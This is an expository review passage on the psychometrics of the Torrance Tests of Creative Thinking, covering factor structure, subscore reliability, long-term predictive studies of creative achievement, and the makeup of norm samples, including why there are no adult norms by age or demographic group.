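The one-factor model fits worst in both columns. Said-Metwaly and colleagues preferred the model with closure in the adaptive factor, but its fit barely differs from that of the model with closure in both factors, and it fitted badly in Yoojoong Kim's sample of pupils. Where closure belongs therefore seems to depend on the sample.

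The almost perfect 0.04 should be given limited weight, because Yoojoong Kim had to let some scores be related in ways that the two factors did not explain, and the finished model had so many adjustable parameters that it could hardly fail to fit. One of these extra relationships was between the number of drawings and the titles. After accounting for the two factors, pupils with more drawings tended to have less abstract titles (a correlation of −.36), possibly because they had less time to think of a good one.

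The pooled data also have weaknesses. Two studies led by Kyung Hee Kim supplied half of the 6,982 people, and the correlations differed greatly from study to study. Even the one-factor model met two of the standard criteria for good fit, so the evidence against it is weaker than it looks from the chi-square alone.

In 2023, Acar and others did a larger meta-analysis of 56 sets of correlations from 11,142 people, including some from dissertations. Two factors again fit the data better than one, regardless of participants' age or whether researchers had used raw or standard scores. However, the factors looked different in Form B, which fewer studies have used. It remains unclear whether a pupil's profile would mean the same thing on both forms.

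### What the two factors might be

The "innovative" and "adaptive" factors take their names from Kirton's theory of two creative styles, and Said-Metwaly and colleagues think the test could show which style a person has. Kirton placed the styles at opposite ends of a single dimension, so if the factors were these styles, people who scored high on one should score low on the other. Among Yoojoong Kim's pupils, those who scored high on one factor tended to score high on the other as well (a correlation of .41). Kyung Hee Kim and her co-authors had already suggested treating adaptation and innovation as separate dimensions, but this departs from Kirton's theory.

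The scoring rules offer a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. A response must count for fluency before it can earn points for originality, so a child who leaves a figure blank loses points for both. This would raise the correlation between the two scores even if having many ideas and having rare ones were quite different abilities.

Several older studies suggest instead that the factors reflect the tasks. In 1974 Plass and colleagues gave both the verbal and figural tests to 111 sixth-graders and found seven factors, which matched the demands of the tasks rather than qualities such as originality. Almeida and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2008 from three studies in Spain and Portugal. So a child who is good at picture completion may score well on that task for fluency, originality and elaboration, but not especially well on the circles task.

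Said-Metwaly and colleagues could not test this because they had only each person's totals across all the activities, which hide any differences between activities. So although the two-factor model best summarizes the five totals, it is unclear whether it describes two mental abilities.

### Evidence from single drawings

Yörük's study examined scores for individual drawings. For each quality, such as originality or humour, the results were consistent with one underlying skill across the figures. This supports adding a quality's points into one total, even though points are easier to earn on some figures than on others.

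Yörük also concluded that some of the qualities overlap so much that the test counts the same skill more than once. Abstractness of titles and expressiveness of titles correlated at .94, and richness and colourfulness of imagery at .93. But these correlations were calculated across figures rather than across children. They show that a figure that makes abstract titles easy also makes expressive titles easy, which could be true even if different children wrote the two kinds of title. The overlap is plausible because the scoring criteria are so similar, but a direct test would compare the children's scores. The study's correlation of only .28 between fluency and originality also compares figures, so it does not contradict the much higher correlations between people's total scores.

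In a 2016 dissertation, *Application of Rasch Measurement Theory to the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking*, Yoruk found that most of the items in Form A were good enough for measuring most of the qualities. Ideally, an estimate of a child's level should not depend on which items the child answered, but Yoruk did not find this for any quality.

### Which scores can be read separately

The verbal and figural tests should be interpreted separately because their scores are weakly correlated. Alabbasi and colleagues cite a correlation of .06, and a study of Turkish seventh-graders found correlations of .33 for fluency and .18 for originality. A child with a low verbal score won't necessarily have a low figural one, so a school that gives only one of the tests will miss some children who would have done well on the other.

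Within the figural test, Alabbasi and colleagues advise teachers to look at every subscore, because a pupil with an ordinary average may be strong in one area. That is sensible if the scores measure different things, but a gap between two scores is less reliable than the scores themselves, especially when they are closely related. If both have the same reliability, the reliability of the gap is:

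(reliability − correlation)/(1 − correlation)

Suppose every subscore has a reliability of .90, which is generous. Given the correlations among Yoojoong Kim's pupils, the reliability of the difference between a pupil's scores for fluency and abstractness of titles is .89, and for elaboration and abstractness of titles it is .81. For fluency and originality, it is only .57, or .36 with Kyung Hee Kim and Cramond's correlation of .844. If a teacher uses these two scores to tell a pupil "you have plenty of ideas, but they aren't very original", the difference between the scores may well be due to chance.

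Fluency and originality are therefore best read together, as a measure of how many ideas, including rare ones, a person produced in the time allowed. Flexibility on the verbal test belongs with them because it correlates closely with fluency. Elaboration and abstractness of titles give different information, so it is reasonable to tell a pupil who had many ideas but few details to spend longer on each drawing.

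Yoojoong Kim recommends that schools replace the single index with an innovative and an adaptive score. This would keep a distinction that the index hides, but the adaptive score is not yet consistent enough for decisions about individual children. Its internal consistency was .61, compared with .84 for the innovative score. On a scale with a standard deviation of 20, a consistency of .61 gives a margin of error of about 24 points on either side of a child's score. Kim also could not fit the two-factor model to boys and girls together.

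Closure doesn't clearly belong to either group, so a teacher should interpret it separately and cautiously. The creative strengths are more useful as comments on particular drawings than as measurements. A teacher doesn't need to know how a child's humor ranks nationally to point out the joke in a picture and encourage the child to try another.

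## Whether the scores predict creative achievement

Schools that select pupils with the Torrance Tests assume that a child who has many rare ideas during the test is more likely than others to do creative work as an adult. Most of the evidence for this comes from a study that Torrance began in 1958. According to Millar's *The Power of Creativity*, Torrance wanted to know whether a test could predict adult achievement and what else encourages and sustains creativity.

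### Five follow-ups

Torrance followed two groups of pupils in Minnesota, both of which took forerunners of the current tests. He tested elementary school pupils from 1958 on, and in 1959 he tested pupils in grades 7 to 12 at the University of Minnesota High School. He later wrote about the high school group in *Creative Young Women in Today's World* (Torrance, 1972).

| Years after the test | Who replied | Number | Main result |
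|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | High school seniors | 46 | Scores correlated with achievement at .39 to .48 |
| 12 | High school pupils from all six grades | 251 | Scores predicted achievement, more strongly for men than for women |
| 22 | Elementary school pupils | 211 | All the scores together correlated with achievement at .63 |
| 40 | Elementary school pupils | 99 | Scores still predicted achievement |
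| 50 | Elementary school pupils | 60 | Scores correlated with personal achievement but not with public achievement |

The former pupils reported their own achievements on questionnaires. They filled in a checklist of creative activities and described the achievements they considered their best, and judges rated the quality of those achievements. Torrance also had judges rate the creativity of their career ambitions, although these ratings don't measure achievement.

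The first group were in their mid-twenties at the seven-year follow-up, when few people have had time to achieve much. The 22-year follow-up reached people of around 30. Its figure of .63 is a multiple correlation: Torrance weighted several test scores to match achievement as closely as possible. Such a combination fits the people it was made for better than it would fit new people. With 211 people and, say, ten scores, the usual correction lowers .63 only to about .61, so the problem is minor here.

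Bonnie Cramond and her colleagues ran the 40-year follow-up and described the tests as "alive and well in the new millennium" in the title of their 2005 report. The results after 50 years were more mixed.

In *Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking as Predictors of Personal and Public Achievement*, Runco, Millar and colleagues (2010) distinguished public achievements, which other people had recognised, from personal ones, which mattered mainly to the person. The 28 men and 32 women were about 56 years old on average. Their childhood scores correlated moderately with personal achievement but not with public achievement. The relationship with personal achievement was curved, so the difference in achievement associated with one extra point varied with the score.

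Public achievement was related to a combination of creativity and intelligence. This may be because people need both to win recognition in a demanding field, but a group of 60 is too small to estimate such combined effects reliably.

In the same follow-up, Runco and colleagues partly answered Torrance's second question, using his checklist of traits of people who go far beyond others in their field. People with public achievements were more likely to love their work, tolerate mistakes and be willing to be in a minority of one. But success might make people more relaxed about mistakes, so these traits may not be causes of achievement.

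### Plucker's reanalysis

The largest estimate in this literature comes from the psychologist Jonathan Plucker, who reanalysed Torrance's data in 1999. He used a structural equation model, which estimates relationships between latent (unobserved) variables. The path coefficient from divergent thinking to adult creative achievement was .60, compared with .19 from IQ.

Both figures are in standard deviations. If two people have the same IQ but one is a standard deviation higher in divergent thinking, the model predicts that person's achievement will be .60 standard deviations higher. If divergent thinking and IQ were unrelated, together they would explain about 40 percent of the differences in achievement (.60² + .19²), and divergent thinking would account for nine-tenths of that.

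The estimate is larger than most raw correlations because the model tries to remove measurement error. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the achievement measure)

*A Reliability Generalization Meta-Analysis of the Creative Achievement Questionnaire* (Yörük and Sen, 2022) reports an average internal consistency of .765 for this widely used questionnaire. If the Torrance test has a reliability of .70 and the true correlation is .60, we would observe a correlation of .60 × √(.70 × .765), or .44, which is in the range that Torrance reported. So the .60 and Torrance's raw correlations may well describe the same relationship.

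Psychologists studying how much divergent thinking matters for creative achievement have good reason to correct the correlation for measurement error. But a school has to choose pupils by their actual scores, errors included, so the raw correlation better predicts how well its choices will turn out.

Plucker's result also isn't a replication, since it uses data from the same people. The latent variable is only whatever the test scores have in common. Because of the fluency confound, that may be mostly the number of ideas a child wrote down.

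The comparison with IQ may also be somewhat unfair. Participants in the 50-year follow-up had a mean IQ of about 126. If they differed less in IQ than children in general do, their IQs would tend to correlate less strongly with later achievement.

### How far to trust the follow-ups

The number of former elementary pupils fell from 211 in the first follow-up to 99 and then to 60, 28 percent of the original number. This dropout could bias the correlation between scores and achievement in either direction. If people with little to report were less likely to reply, those who remained would differ less in achievement, which usually weakens a correlation. But if high scorers with little to report were especially unlikely to reply, the correlation would overstate how well the scores predict achievement.

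Self-report is a more serious problem because the test and the questionnaire are similar tasks. A person who readily lists 40 uses for a tin can may also readily list 40 achievements, so some of the correlation could reflect a lasting willingness to write long answers. The judges' ratings reduce this problem, but the judges saw only what people chose to describe.

These correlations are imprecise because the samples are small. With 46 people, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of .48 runs from .22 to .68, and around .39 it runs from .11 to .61. The true relationship could be weak or strong.

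Researchers in these studies also had several test scores, several kinds of achievement and two sexes to compare. If someone runs 20 independent comparisons where no real relationship exists, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Runco and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which can detect a relationship in only one direction. In a sample of 60, this lowers the smallest significant correlation from about .25 to about .21.

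In the 50-year follow-up, men had more public achievements than women, but their personal achievements were similar. Many of the girls Torrance tested around 1960 had fewer chances of a public career than the boys in their class, which may explain some of the difference. In that case, the scores would predict women's public achievements poorly even if they measured the girls' potential well.

Even if the correlation of .4 is accurate, it leaves 84 percent of the variance in achievement unexplained (1 − .4²). If a school picked the top tenth of its pupils on the test, and scores and adult achievement were both normally distributed, about 27 percent of those pupils would end up in the top tenth for achievement, compared with 10 percent of pupils picked at random.

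The 50-year analysis used scores for fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. It did not include abstractness of titles or resistance to premature closure, which make up two-fifths of the average in today's Creativity Index, or the bonus points for creative strengths. A school that selects pupils by the index is therefore relying on evidence about a rather different score.

### Smaller numbers from pooled studies

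Pooled results from many studies are weaker than Torrance's. In 2008 Kyung Hee Kim found that creative achievement had an average correlation of about .22 with divergent thinking and .17 with IQ. *S-DAT* (2025), a paper on automated scoring, cites a later estimate by da Costa and colleagues of about .27 for divergent thinking and creativity.

In the most recent of these analyses, *Divergent Thinking and Creative Achievement* (2024), Said-Metwaly, Taylor and colleagues pooled 70 studies. They found that divergent thinking and creative achievement shared only about 3 percent of their variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about .17. If a school picked the top tenth of its pupils by test score, and scores had a correlation of .2 with achievement, about 17 percent of those picked would reach the top tenth in achievement.

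These averages don't directly contradict the long-term study. In 58 of the 70 studies, researchers measured achievement at about the same time as divergent thinking, usually in students. A 20-year-old with great potential may have no achievements yet. Many studies also used a single test score, whereas Torrance's .63 is based on several scores combined. On some achievement questionnaires, most people score near zero and a few score very high, so the correlation depends heavily on those few.

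Still, the pooled studies are independent of one another, unlike the Minnesota follow-ups. Seven studies on the list used the Torrance Tests and followed people over time, and five of those are follow-ups of Torrance's own pupils. The other two followed 111 seventh-graders in Canada for five years and 130 in Australia for up to ten. No group other than Torrance's pupils has been big enough, or followed for long enough, to confirm a correlation of .4 or more over several decades.

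For comparison, *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) describes a study that measured children's intelligence at ages 11 and 13 and their creative achievements at 52. The correlation was .05 for one intelligence test, with 1,594 people, and .09 for another, with 255. If a childhood creativity test really predicts achievement at .4 after 40 years, it does far better than these tests did. Such a remarkable difference is a reason to want a second study before relying on the first.

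### One creativity or many

The psychologist John Baer has a more basic objection, that creativity is specific to a field and so no general test can capture it. A composer who invents melodies easily may not think of original uses for a tin can. In Baer's studies, people made several kinds of work, such as poems, stories and collages, and experts rated each piece. People who did well on one kind of work were not much more likely to do well on another.

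On this view, a test of unusual uses measures how good people are at thinking of unusual uses. *Back to the Basics* makes the related argument that the Alternate Uses Task, a similar exercise with common objects, doesn't resemble everyday creative activities such as cooking, web design or songwriting.

Cramond and other defenders of the tests can point to the follow-up studies, in which scores predicted achievement even though Torrance's pupils went into many different fields. If creativity were entirely specific to a field, a general test should have failed. Defenders can also argue on practical grounds that most eight-year-olds have not chosen a field yet, so a school that wants to encourage both future inventors and future novelists needs to look for something the two might have in common.

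The way the follow-ups counted achievements weakens the first reply. A questionnaire that adds up achievements in different fields gives a high total to someone who paints a little, writes a little and starts a club. Baer's claim is about how good a person is in one field, so a better test would be whether the scores predict which of two chemists does more original chemistry. The judges' ratings of people's best achievements come closer to this, but the judges were still comparing achievements in different fields, such as a song and a patent.

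A recent twin study supports the defenders on a different point. Bates (2026), in *Creative Achievement*, analysed data from 2,141 Australian twins and found a common factor behind achievement in art, science and enterprise (business, the military and politics), so people with achievements in one area tended to have them in the others. Identical twins were more alike in achievement than fraternal twins, and Bates estimated that genes accounted for 56 percent of the differences between people on this factor.

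The twins reported all these achievements on the same questionnaire, so some of the common factor could come from a tendency to rate oneself generously. They also did not take the Torrance Tests, so even if there is a general disposition to create, a separate study would have to show that counting rare ideas measures it.

Both sides can be partly right. A general ability to produce ideas may help a little in every field, while knowledge and practice in the field matter more. This would fit the modest pooled correlations and the findings of *Creativity in the Advertisement Domain* (Agnoli, Mastria and colleagues, 2019). Among 69 people working in advertising, with ten years in the job on average, experience significantly predicted creative achievement. Fluency correlated with achievement at .35, but originality was uncorrelated with it (−.01). Fluent people may get more work done, or may list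 more of it on a questionnaire.

### Overlap with intelligence and with other tests

To give schools new information, the tests must also measure something that intelligence tests do not. In 1968 the psychologist Michael Wallach objected that there was very little proof that they did. Torrance had shown that the two kinds of test picked out largely different children, but their scores are still related.

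Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, pooled 849 correlations from 112 studies of 34,610 people and found an average correlation of .25 between the two after correcting for measurement error. The correlation rose to between .31 and .37 when examiners ran the session like a test, told people to be creative and scored originality. Intelligence plausibly helps more under these conditions because people have to search deliberately for unusual ideas.

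Because IQ and divergent thinking correlate at only .25, the tests could add a good deal of information beyond IQ. The pooled figures allow a rough estimate of how much they add. If IQ correlates with achievement at .17 and divergent thinking at .22, IQ alone explains 2.9 percent of the differences in achievement, and the two together explain 6.3 percent, which is more than double but still small. Karwowski and colleagues' newer estimate of the correlation between intelligence and creative achievement is .16, almost the same as Kim's, and the relationship was stronger for science than for the arts.

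It is harder to show that the Torrance Tests measure something different from other tests of divergent thinking. The verbal tests use the field's usual scores, and there is no clear evidence that Torrance's tasks involve more of the creative process than Guilford's narrower ones. The studies that Said-Metwaly and colleagues pooled are therefore relevant to the Torrance Tests, including the studies that used another test.

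The verbal and figural (drawing) Torrance Tests correlate only weakly with each other. This agrees with the conclusion of Warne and colleagues in 2022, cited by Bates, that verbal and figural measures of divergent thinking do not form a coherent construct. Children's scores on the verbal test may well correlate more strongly with their scores on another company's verbal test than with their scores on the Torrance drawing test. Researchers should therefore say which of the two tests predicted achievement, and a school that uses only the drawing test shouldn't rely on results from the verbal one.

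### People first tested as adults

Very little of this evidence comes from people who took the tests as adults. Only two of the 70 studies in Said-Metwaly and colleagues' analysis tested people in college and measured their achievements later, and neither used the Torrance Tests. One followed undergraduates for a year and a half, and the other followed 30 people, 28 of them men, for 15 years.

Another 24 studies gave adults the full Torrance Tests or the short version for adults, but measured achievement at the same time. People who have many ideas may achieve more, but a correlation could also arise because people in creative jobs practice having ideas every day. In the advertising study, more experienced people gave more original answers (a correlation of .28), so at least some of the correlation between scores and achievement may come from the job.

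Zabelina, Condon and Beeman (2014) compared two ways of scoring the short adult test in *Do dimensional psychopathology measures relate to creative achievement or divergent thinking?* They gave the test to 100 university students, who also reported their creative achievements. Scores based on the manual correlated with achievement at .15, which was not significantly different from zero. Judges' ratings of the creativity of the same answers correlated with achievement at .32. The two sets of scores correlated with each other at only .56.

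The two confidence intervals overlap a good deal (−.04 to .36 and .15 to .47), so the difference may be partly due to chance. But we would expect this difference if judges notice when an idea is clever or well put and a scorer with a list of common answers does not. The manual's rules make scoring more uniform, but they may also weaken the scores' connection with real creative work.

*The Validity of the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking*, a master's thesis by Avner (1974), found almost no connection between art students' test scores and the creativity of their work. The 34 students, aged 19 to 39, took the tests and did a 15-minute creative exercise devised by an art professor who had not seen the tests. Seven other art professors ranked the results of the exercise. The nine correlations between test scores and rankings ranged from .00 to .13, and Avner concluded that the tests were not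 appropriate for adult art students.

The professors hardly agreed about which work was creative, and their rankings correlated at only about .16 on average. Averaging seven such rankings raises the reliability to about .57, but a true correlation of .4 would still appear as about .3. A study of 34 people would miss a correlation of that size more often than detect it, so the result is weak evidence that the tests are useless for artists. The low agreement among experts in one field does show how hard it is to find a good standard to check the tests against.

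The same professors mostly liked the test. All seven approved of the unusual uses, "just suppose", picture completion and circles activities, but only four approved of the asking and guessing tasks. Two thought the childish illustrations might stifle adults' creativity. The professors' approval is evidence that the tasks look like creative thinking to people who teach art, but the students' results provide no evidence that the scores could predict which students would do the most creative work.

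Avner also describes a more favourable result from 1961, when Wallace gave an early version of the tests to saleswomen in a large department store. Those in a department judged to be creative scored higher than those in a department judged not to be. But Wallace compared the departments at only one point in time. The store may have put its more imaginative staff in the creative department, or the work there may have given them practice. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would have to test new employees before they started work and compare their scores with what they did over the following years.

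## Who is in the norm group, and why adults have no norms by demographic group

The Torrance norm groups include few adults, as does the research on what the scores predict. This affects anyone who takes the tests after high school, because a percentile rank depends as much on who is in the norm group as on the test-taker's answers.

### One score, six percentile ranks

A norm table gives the percentile rank for each raw score. If the publisher replaces the norm group, the same booklet gets a different percentile.

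An Argentine study shows how much the choice of group can matter. Krumm, Lemos and Arán Filippetti (2017), in *Test de Pensamiento Creativo de Torrance (TTCT)*, gave Form B of the verbal test to 432 people aged 15 to 24 in the province of Entre Ríos. They made a separate norm table for each sex in three age groups. Here is where an originality score of 39 falls in each table:

| Comparison group | People in the group | Percentile for a score of 39 |
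|---|---|---|
| Boys aged 15–17 | 36 | about 73rd |
| Girls aged 15–17 | 91 | about 68th |
| Men aged 18–20 | 81 | 65th |
| Women aged 18–20 | 91 | 45th |
| Men aged 21–24 | 79 | 60th |
| Women aged 21–24 | 54 | 40th |

Producing 39 rare ideas is well above average for a 16-year-old boy but below average for a 22-year-old woman. Some of this difference is chance, because the groups are small. In a group of 54 people, a percentile near the middle of the table has a margin of error of about 13 points.

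Norms also shift over time. ERB, an American testing organisation, updated the norms of a school test in 2022. According to its *All About the Data*, the new norm group included pupils tested during the pandemic, who had done slightly worse than earlier pupils, so the same score now earned a slightly higher percentile.

Scores on the Torrance drawing test have shifted more. Kyung Hee Kim's *The Creativity Crisis* (2011) reports an average raw score for elaboration of 8.45 in the 1984 norm sample and 5.34 in the 2008 sample. If we ignore differences between grades, a raw score of 7 would give a standard score of 90 (about the 31st percentile) with the 1984 norms and 120 (about the 84th) with the 2008 norms.

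### The samples, edition by edition

Kim obtained the norm data for the drawing test from the publisher. The samples are very large, but they contain few adults.

| Year of the norms | People in the sample | Adults among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3,150 | – |
| 1974 | 19,111 | – |
| 1984 | 37,814 | 984 |
| 1990 | 88,355 | 2,846 |
| 1998 | 54,151 | 0 |
| 2008 | 70,018 | 582 |
| 2017 | about 60,900 | – |

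Kim does not list the adults separately, but we can work out how many there were in 1984, 1990 and 2008 from her t-tests. The degrees of freedom in these tests equal the number of people compared minus 2. The 1998 and 2008 samples together have 124,169 people, and the four school-age groups in her comparison of those years add up to 123,587. The 1998 sample had no adults, so the remaining 582 must be the adults of 2008. Subtracting 582 from the number of adults in her other comparisons gives the numbers for 1984 and 1990.

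The 2017 figure also comes from subtraction. Kim's *Creativity Crisis Update* (2021) covers 273,441 people in the norm data from 1990 to 2017, and subtracting the 1990, 1998 and 2008 samples leaves about 60,900.

Adults made up less than 1 percent of the 2008 sample. Two-thirds of the people in the 1998 and 2008 samples were in kindergarten to third grade, and only 2 percent were in high school. Although the national sample included 70,000 people, a 17-year-old's percentile depends on a few hundred of them.

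The 1998 manual gives a total of 55,600 pupils, slightly more than Kim does, and 57.6 percent of them came from the western United States. Only a little over a fifth of Americans lived in the West at the 2000 census, so western pupils were heavily overrepresented in that edition. Kim, however, calls the samples geographically balanced because they cover the central, northeastern, southeastern and western regions.

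The verbal test has its own norms. In *The originality of machines*, Guzik, Byrge and Gilde (2023) compared GPT-4 with the publisher's adult group for this test. The group consists of 2,718 people in "grades 13-plus", whose results the publisher compiled in 2016. American schools end at grade 12, so "13-plus" covers everyone who has left high school.

### How people got into the samples

According to Kim, the publisher, STS, reported neither how it sampled these people nor their relevant demographics, so outsiders do not know how many were women, Black, poor or in a gifted programme. Guzik and colleagues describe the publisher's use of "the same demographic makeup" for decades as a strength of the tests, but without the figures nobody can check that the makeup has stayed the same.

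The publisher probably uses booklets that schools send in for scoring, so it can't control who is in the samples. This would explain why more than half of the test-takers come from the West, and why there are so many small children and so few teenagers. A publisher designing a national sample would be unlikely to choose those proportions.

If this is right, the norm group is a sample of pupils tested by the publisher's customers, and its average depends on which pupils the schools chose to test. Some schools test only pupils whom teachers have nominated as gifted. A norm group with many such pupils would have a high average, and an ordinary child would rank below the 50th percentile. Other districts test a whole grade, which would lower the average. The proportion of each could easily change from one edition to the next.

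This weakens the best-known conclusion drawn from the norm data. Kim found that several average scores had fallen since 1990, especially among the youngest children, and argued that Americans were becoming less creative. Barbot and Said-Metwaly (2020), in *Is There Really a Creativity Crisis?*, reanalysed the norm samples, including those from the latest edition, covering more than 330,000 people, and disputed her conclusion. Many of the changes were small. Average fluency, for instance, fell by 0.13 standard deviations between 1990 and 1998 and by 0.06 in the following decade. A modest change in the mix of schools could produce declines of that size.

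It is hard to believe that the results for adults reflect a change in the population. Their average elaboration score fell by 1.54 standard deviations between 1984 and 2008, so the average adult of 2008 would have been at about the 6th percentile in 1984. Kim attributes this to people of all ages losing the ability to elaborate on ideas. But the study compares 984 adults and 582 adults of unknown origin, and a change in who took the test, or in how scorers counted details, could explain the drop just as well.

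### A university compares its students with the nation

Washburn University's *Results from the 2017-18 Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking* shows the difficulty of using an undescribed norm group. The Kansas university tested 113 students, nearly all seniors, to find out how well it was teaching creative thinking. The students signed up online and received a five-dollar coffee voucher. About three-quarters were women, and more than half were studying nursing.

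Their average percentile on the verbal test was 52.5. We would expect this if the adult norm group consisted largely of students like them, but also if students and other adults had similar scores, so it is only weak evidence about who is in the group.

On the drawing test, the students' average standard scores were close to 100 for four of the five abilities, but only 67.8 for elaboration, which is at about the 5th percentile. Perhaps the students, whose reward was a coffee voucher, did not bother with details. The norm group may also have included people who drew unusually carefully, or the scorers' standards may have changed.

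Washburn University students tested in 2015 had an average national percentile of 62.9 on the drawing test, compared with 35.9 for the later group. The two groups studied different subjects, which the university mentions as a possible reason for the difference. A new edition of the norms also came out in about 2017, so the publisher may have compared the two groups with different people. The average local percentile was about 50 in both years because local percentiles compare a university's students only with one another.

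The university nevertheless concluded that its students had outperformed others nationwide, because their average scores were above 0. The national average on this scale is 100 and nobody gets a standard score near 0, so a score above 0 does not show better than average performance. The students' mean percentiles for the drawing test and the Creativity Index were both well below 50.

### Adulthood as a single level

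The publisher, STS, provides norms by grade and by age. Each grade has its own set of norms, and adults have one set. The age norms for the drawing test run from five to "eighteen years and beyond", and those for the verbal test run from six to adult. Nine-year-olds are compared with others their own age, but all adults share one table, whether they are 19 or 70.

This could be a problem because adults' scores may vary with age. The tests are timed, and people tend to write more slowly in old age, which makes it harder to score well on fluency. But experience may give older people more to draw on when they think of uses or consequences. In Argentina, Krumm and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 24 scored higher than those aged 15 to 17, but they found no significant difference between the groups aged 18 to 20 and 21 to 24. Their study included no one over 24, so it doesn't show whether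 scores change later in adulthood.

Intelligence tests, by contrast, have adult norms by age. The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, published by Pearson in 2008, has norms from 2,200 Americans aged 16 to 90. Pearson divided them into 13 age bands, chose them to match the census in sex, education, ethnicity and region, and tells users the makeup of the sample. The sample is smaller than the 2,718 people behind the adult norms for the verbal Torrance test, but a 70-year-old can compare their score with those of people their own age.

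Such a sample takes a lot of organisation. Pearson's *Field Research Examiner Hub*, a page for people helping to standardise the next edition of its intelligence test for children, shows some of the work involved. Pearson assigns testing sessions to examiners and lends them tablets for the digital ones. It also runs separate studies of groups such as English learners and children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

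The publisher of the Torrance Tests sells a test specifically for adults, the Abbreviated Torrance Test for Adults (ATTA). Kathy Goff and Torrance wrote this 15-minute version. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln's catalogue page for a review of it, *Abbreviated Torrance Test for Adults*, dates the test to 2002. The ATTA has four scores that depend on a norm group and a checklist of fifteen other signs of creativity that do not.

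The ATTA has its own norm sample, so its results can't be used interchangeably with percentiles from the full tests. They are also coarser. *Enhanced white matter fiber tract of the cortical visual system*, a brain-imaging study of visual artists that used a Chinese version, reports that the total is converted to a creativity level from 1 ("minimal") to 7 ("substantial"). STS lists only one level for the test, "Adult", so the short version does not solve the problem of comparing a 19-year-old with a 70-year-old.

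### Anonymity and a belief in fairness

Kim gives one reason for the lack of demographic information, which is that STS does not publicise data about examinees, partly to keep them anonymous. This is a good reason to withhold individual records, but STS could publish totals and still keep examinees anonymous, since nobody can identify a child from the statement that 51 percent of a sample of 70,000 were girls.

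Other companies that test children publish such totals. Aperture Education's *What populations were used as norms for the DESSA* describes the norm samples for a rating scale of pupils' social and emotional skills by gender, race, ethnicity, region, family income and special education status. The latest sample contains 1,550 pupils, far fewer than the Torrance samples.

The publisher may also have seen little point in recording who was in each sample because it believed the tests were fair to everyone, although this is an inference. Kim cites studies from 1971, 1972 and 1993 as evidence that the drawing test is fair with respect to gender, race, language background and social class, but she does not connect this with the missing demographic detail. Using a belief in fairness to justify leaving out that detail would be circular, because researchers need it to compare groups and check whether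 the tests are fair. Yoojoong Kim notes that researchers have rarely tested the belief.

Both explanations are about the missing description of the samples. Neither includes a stated decision against separate norms for women, ethnic groups or people in their fifties, so the explanations for why those norms are missing are also inferences.

### Schools, money and the law

The most convincing explanation is that schools are the main customers. Scholastic Testing Service's ordering rules list teachers, counsellors, other school staff and graduate students doing research as buyers. The Ohio Department of Education's *Assessment Information Form* for 2024–25 lists the tests as approved for identifying gifted pupils from kindergarten to grade 12, and Georgia applies its cut-off within a pupil's grade or age group. These customers need tables by grade and age, which the publisher sells, and few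 of them need tables for adults of a particular age, such as 45-year-olds.

Researchers have shown little demand for adult norms either, because they usually compare people within their own study, and raw scores are enough for that. The Alternate Uses Task, another popular test in creativity research, has no standardised norms at all.

Cost probably matters as well. Schoolchildren are already in a classroom, and their schools pay for the test. Someone has to find adults and persuade them to give up more than an hour, and a trained scorer then has to mark every booklet by hand. If finding, testing and scoring one adult cost $150, a sample of 2,200 would cost $330,000, a lot for a product that few people would buy.

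American law may also discourage norms by race or sex, though it is at most a partial explanation. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 amended Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. Employers and employment agencies choosing people for jobs or promotions may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The change ended a practice of the US Employment Service, which in the 1980s ranked applicants on an aptitude test by comparing them only with others of the same ethnic group.

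Companies also use the Torrance Tests, according to Kim, so the law would stop them from using separate norms for men and women to select staff. It does not forbid publishers to describe their samples or researchers to compare groups. Nor does it apply to selecting pupils for gifted programmes, although the constitutional guarantee of equal protection would restrict public schools from treating pupils differently by race. The ban doesn't cover age or education, so it cannot explain why adults have no age bands. The Torrance Tests had already been on sale for 25 years when Congress passed the ban.

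### What 2,718 people can support

Separate norms for every combination of two sexes, five age bands and four ethnic groups would require 40 groups (2 × 5 × 4). Dividing the 2,718 adults in the verbal sample among them would leave an average of about 68 people in each. Only 1 percent of a group scores above its 99th percentile, and 1 percent of 68 is less than one person.

The table would then be useless at the top, where schools and researchers most want to tell people apart. In about half of the 40 groups, we would expect nobody tested to score in the true top 1 percent for that group. The highest score listed for each group would depend on one person's luck that day. The Argentine norms already have this problem. Among the 36 boys aged 15 to 17, the 90th percentile for fluency is 67 ideas, only three below the highest score of 70.

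Ordinary scores would become less precise too. A percentile near the middle has a margin of error of about 2 points with 2,718 people, but about 12 points with 68. The groups would also be unequal in size, so an ethnic group that made up 6 percent of the sample would have only about 16 people in each combination of sex and age.

To have ten people above the 99th percentile in each of the 40 groups, the publisher would need 1,000 people per group, or 40,000 adults. At $150 each, the sample would cost $6 million.

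The publisher could make separate tables by sex or by age with its existing sample of 2,718 people. If half were women, the table for each sex would be based on 1,359 people, about 14 of them above the 99th percentile. Five equal age bands would have about 544 people each. The small sample therefore explains why nobody offers norms for a group as narrow as Hispanic women in their thirties, but it doesn't explain the lack of norms for all people in their thirties.

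It also cannot explain why children have no norms by sex or ethnicity. The 2008 sample contained more than 69,000 pupils, which is plenty for separate tables in the lower grades. The publisher seems to have chosen not to produce such norms for any age, perhaps because it thought the tests were fair, schools did not ask for them, or it expected objections.

Statisticians can also use regression-based norming, which doesn't divide the sample into small groups. They use everyone in the sample to estimate how the whole range of scores changes with age, then read the percentiles for each age from the resulting curves. This usually requires fewer people for the same precision, and it prevents sudden jumps, such as a person's percentile changing on their thirtieth birthday because they have moved into another table. The publisher would only need to know each adult's age.

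### Should people be scored against their own group?

A publisher can use demographic information without changing anyone's score. It can describe its sample, so that test takers know whom they are being compared with. It can also report group averages. Washburn University, for example, found an average Creativity Index of 103.6 for its female students and 101.7 for its male students, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reporting these averages did not change any student's percentile.

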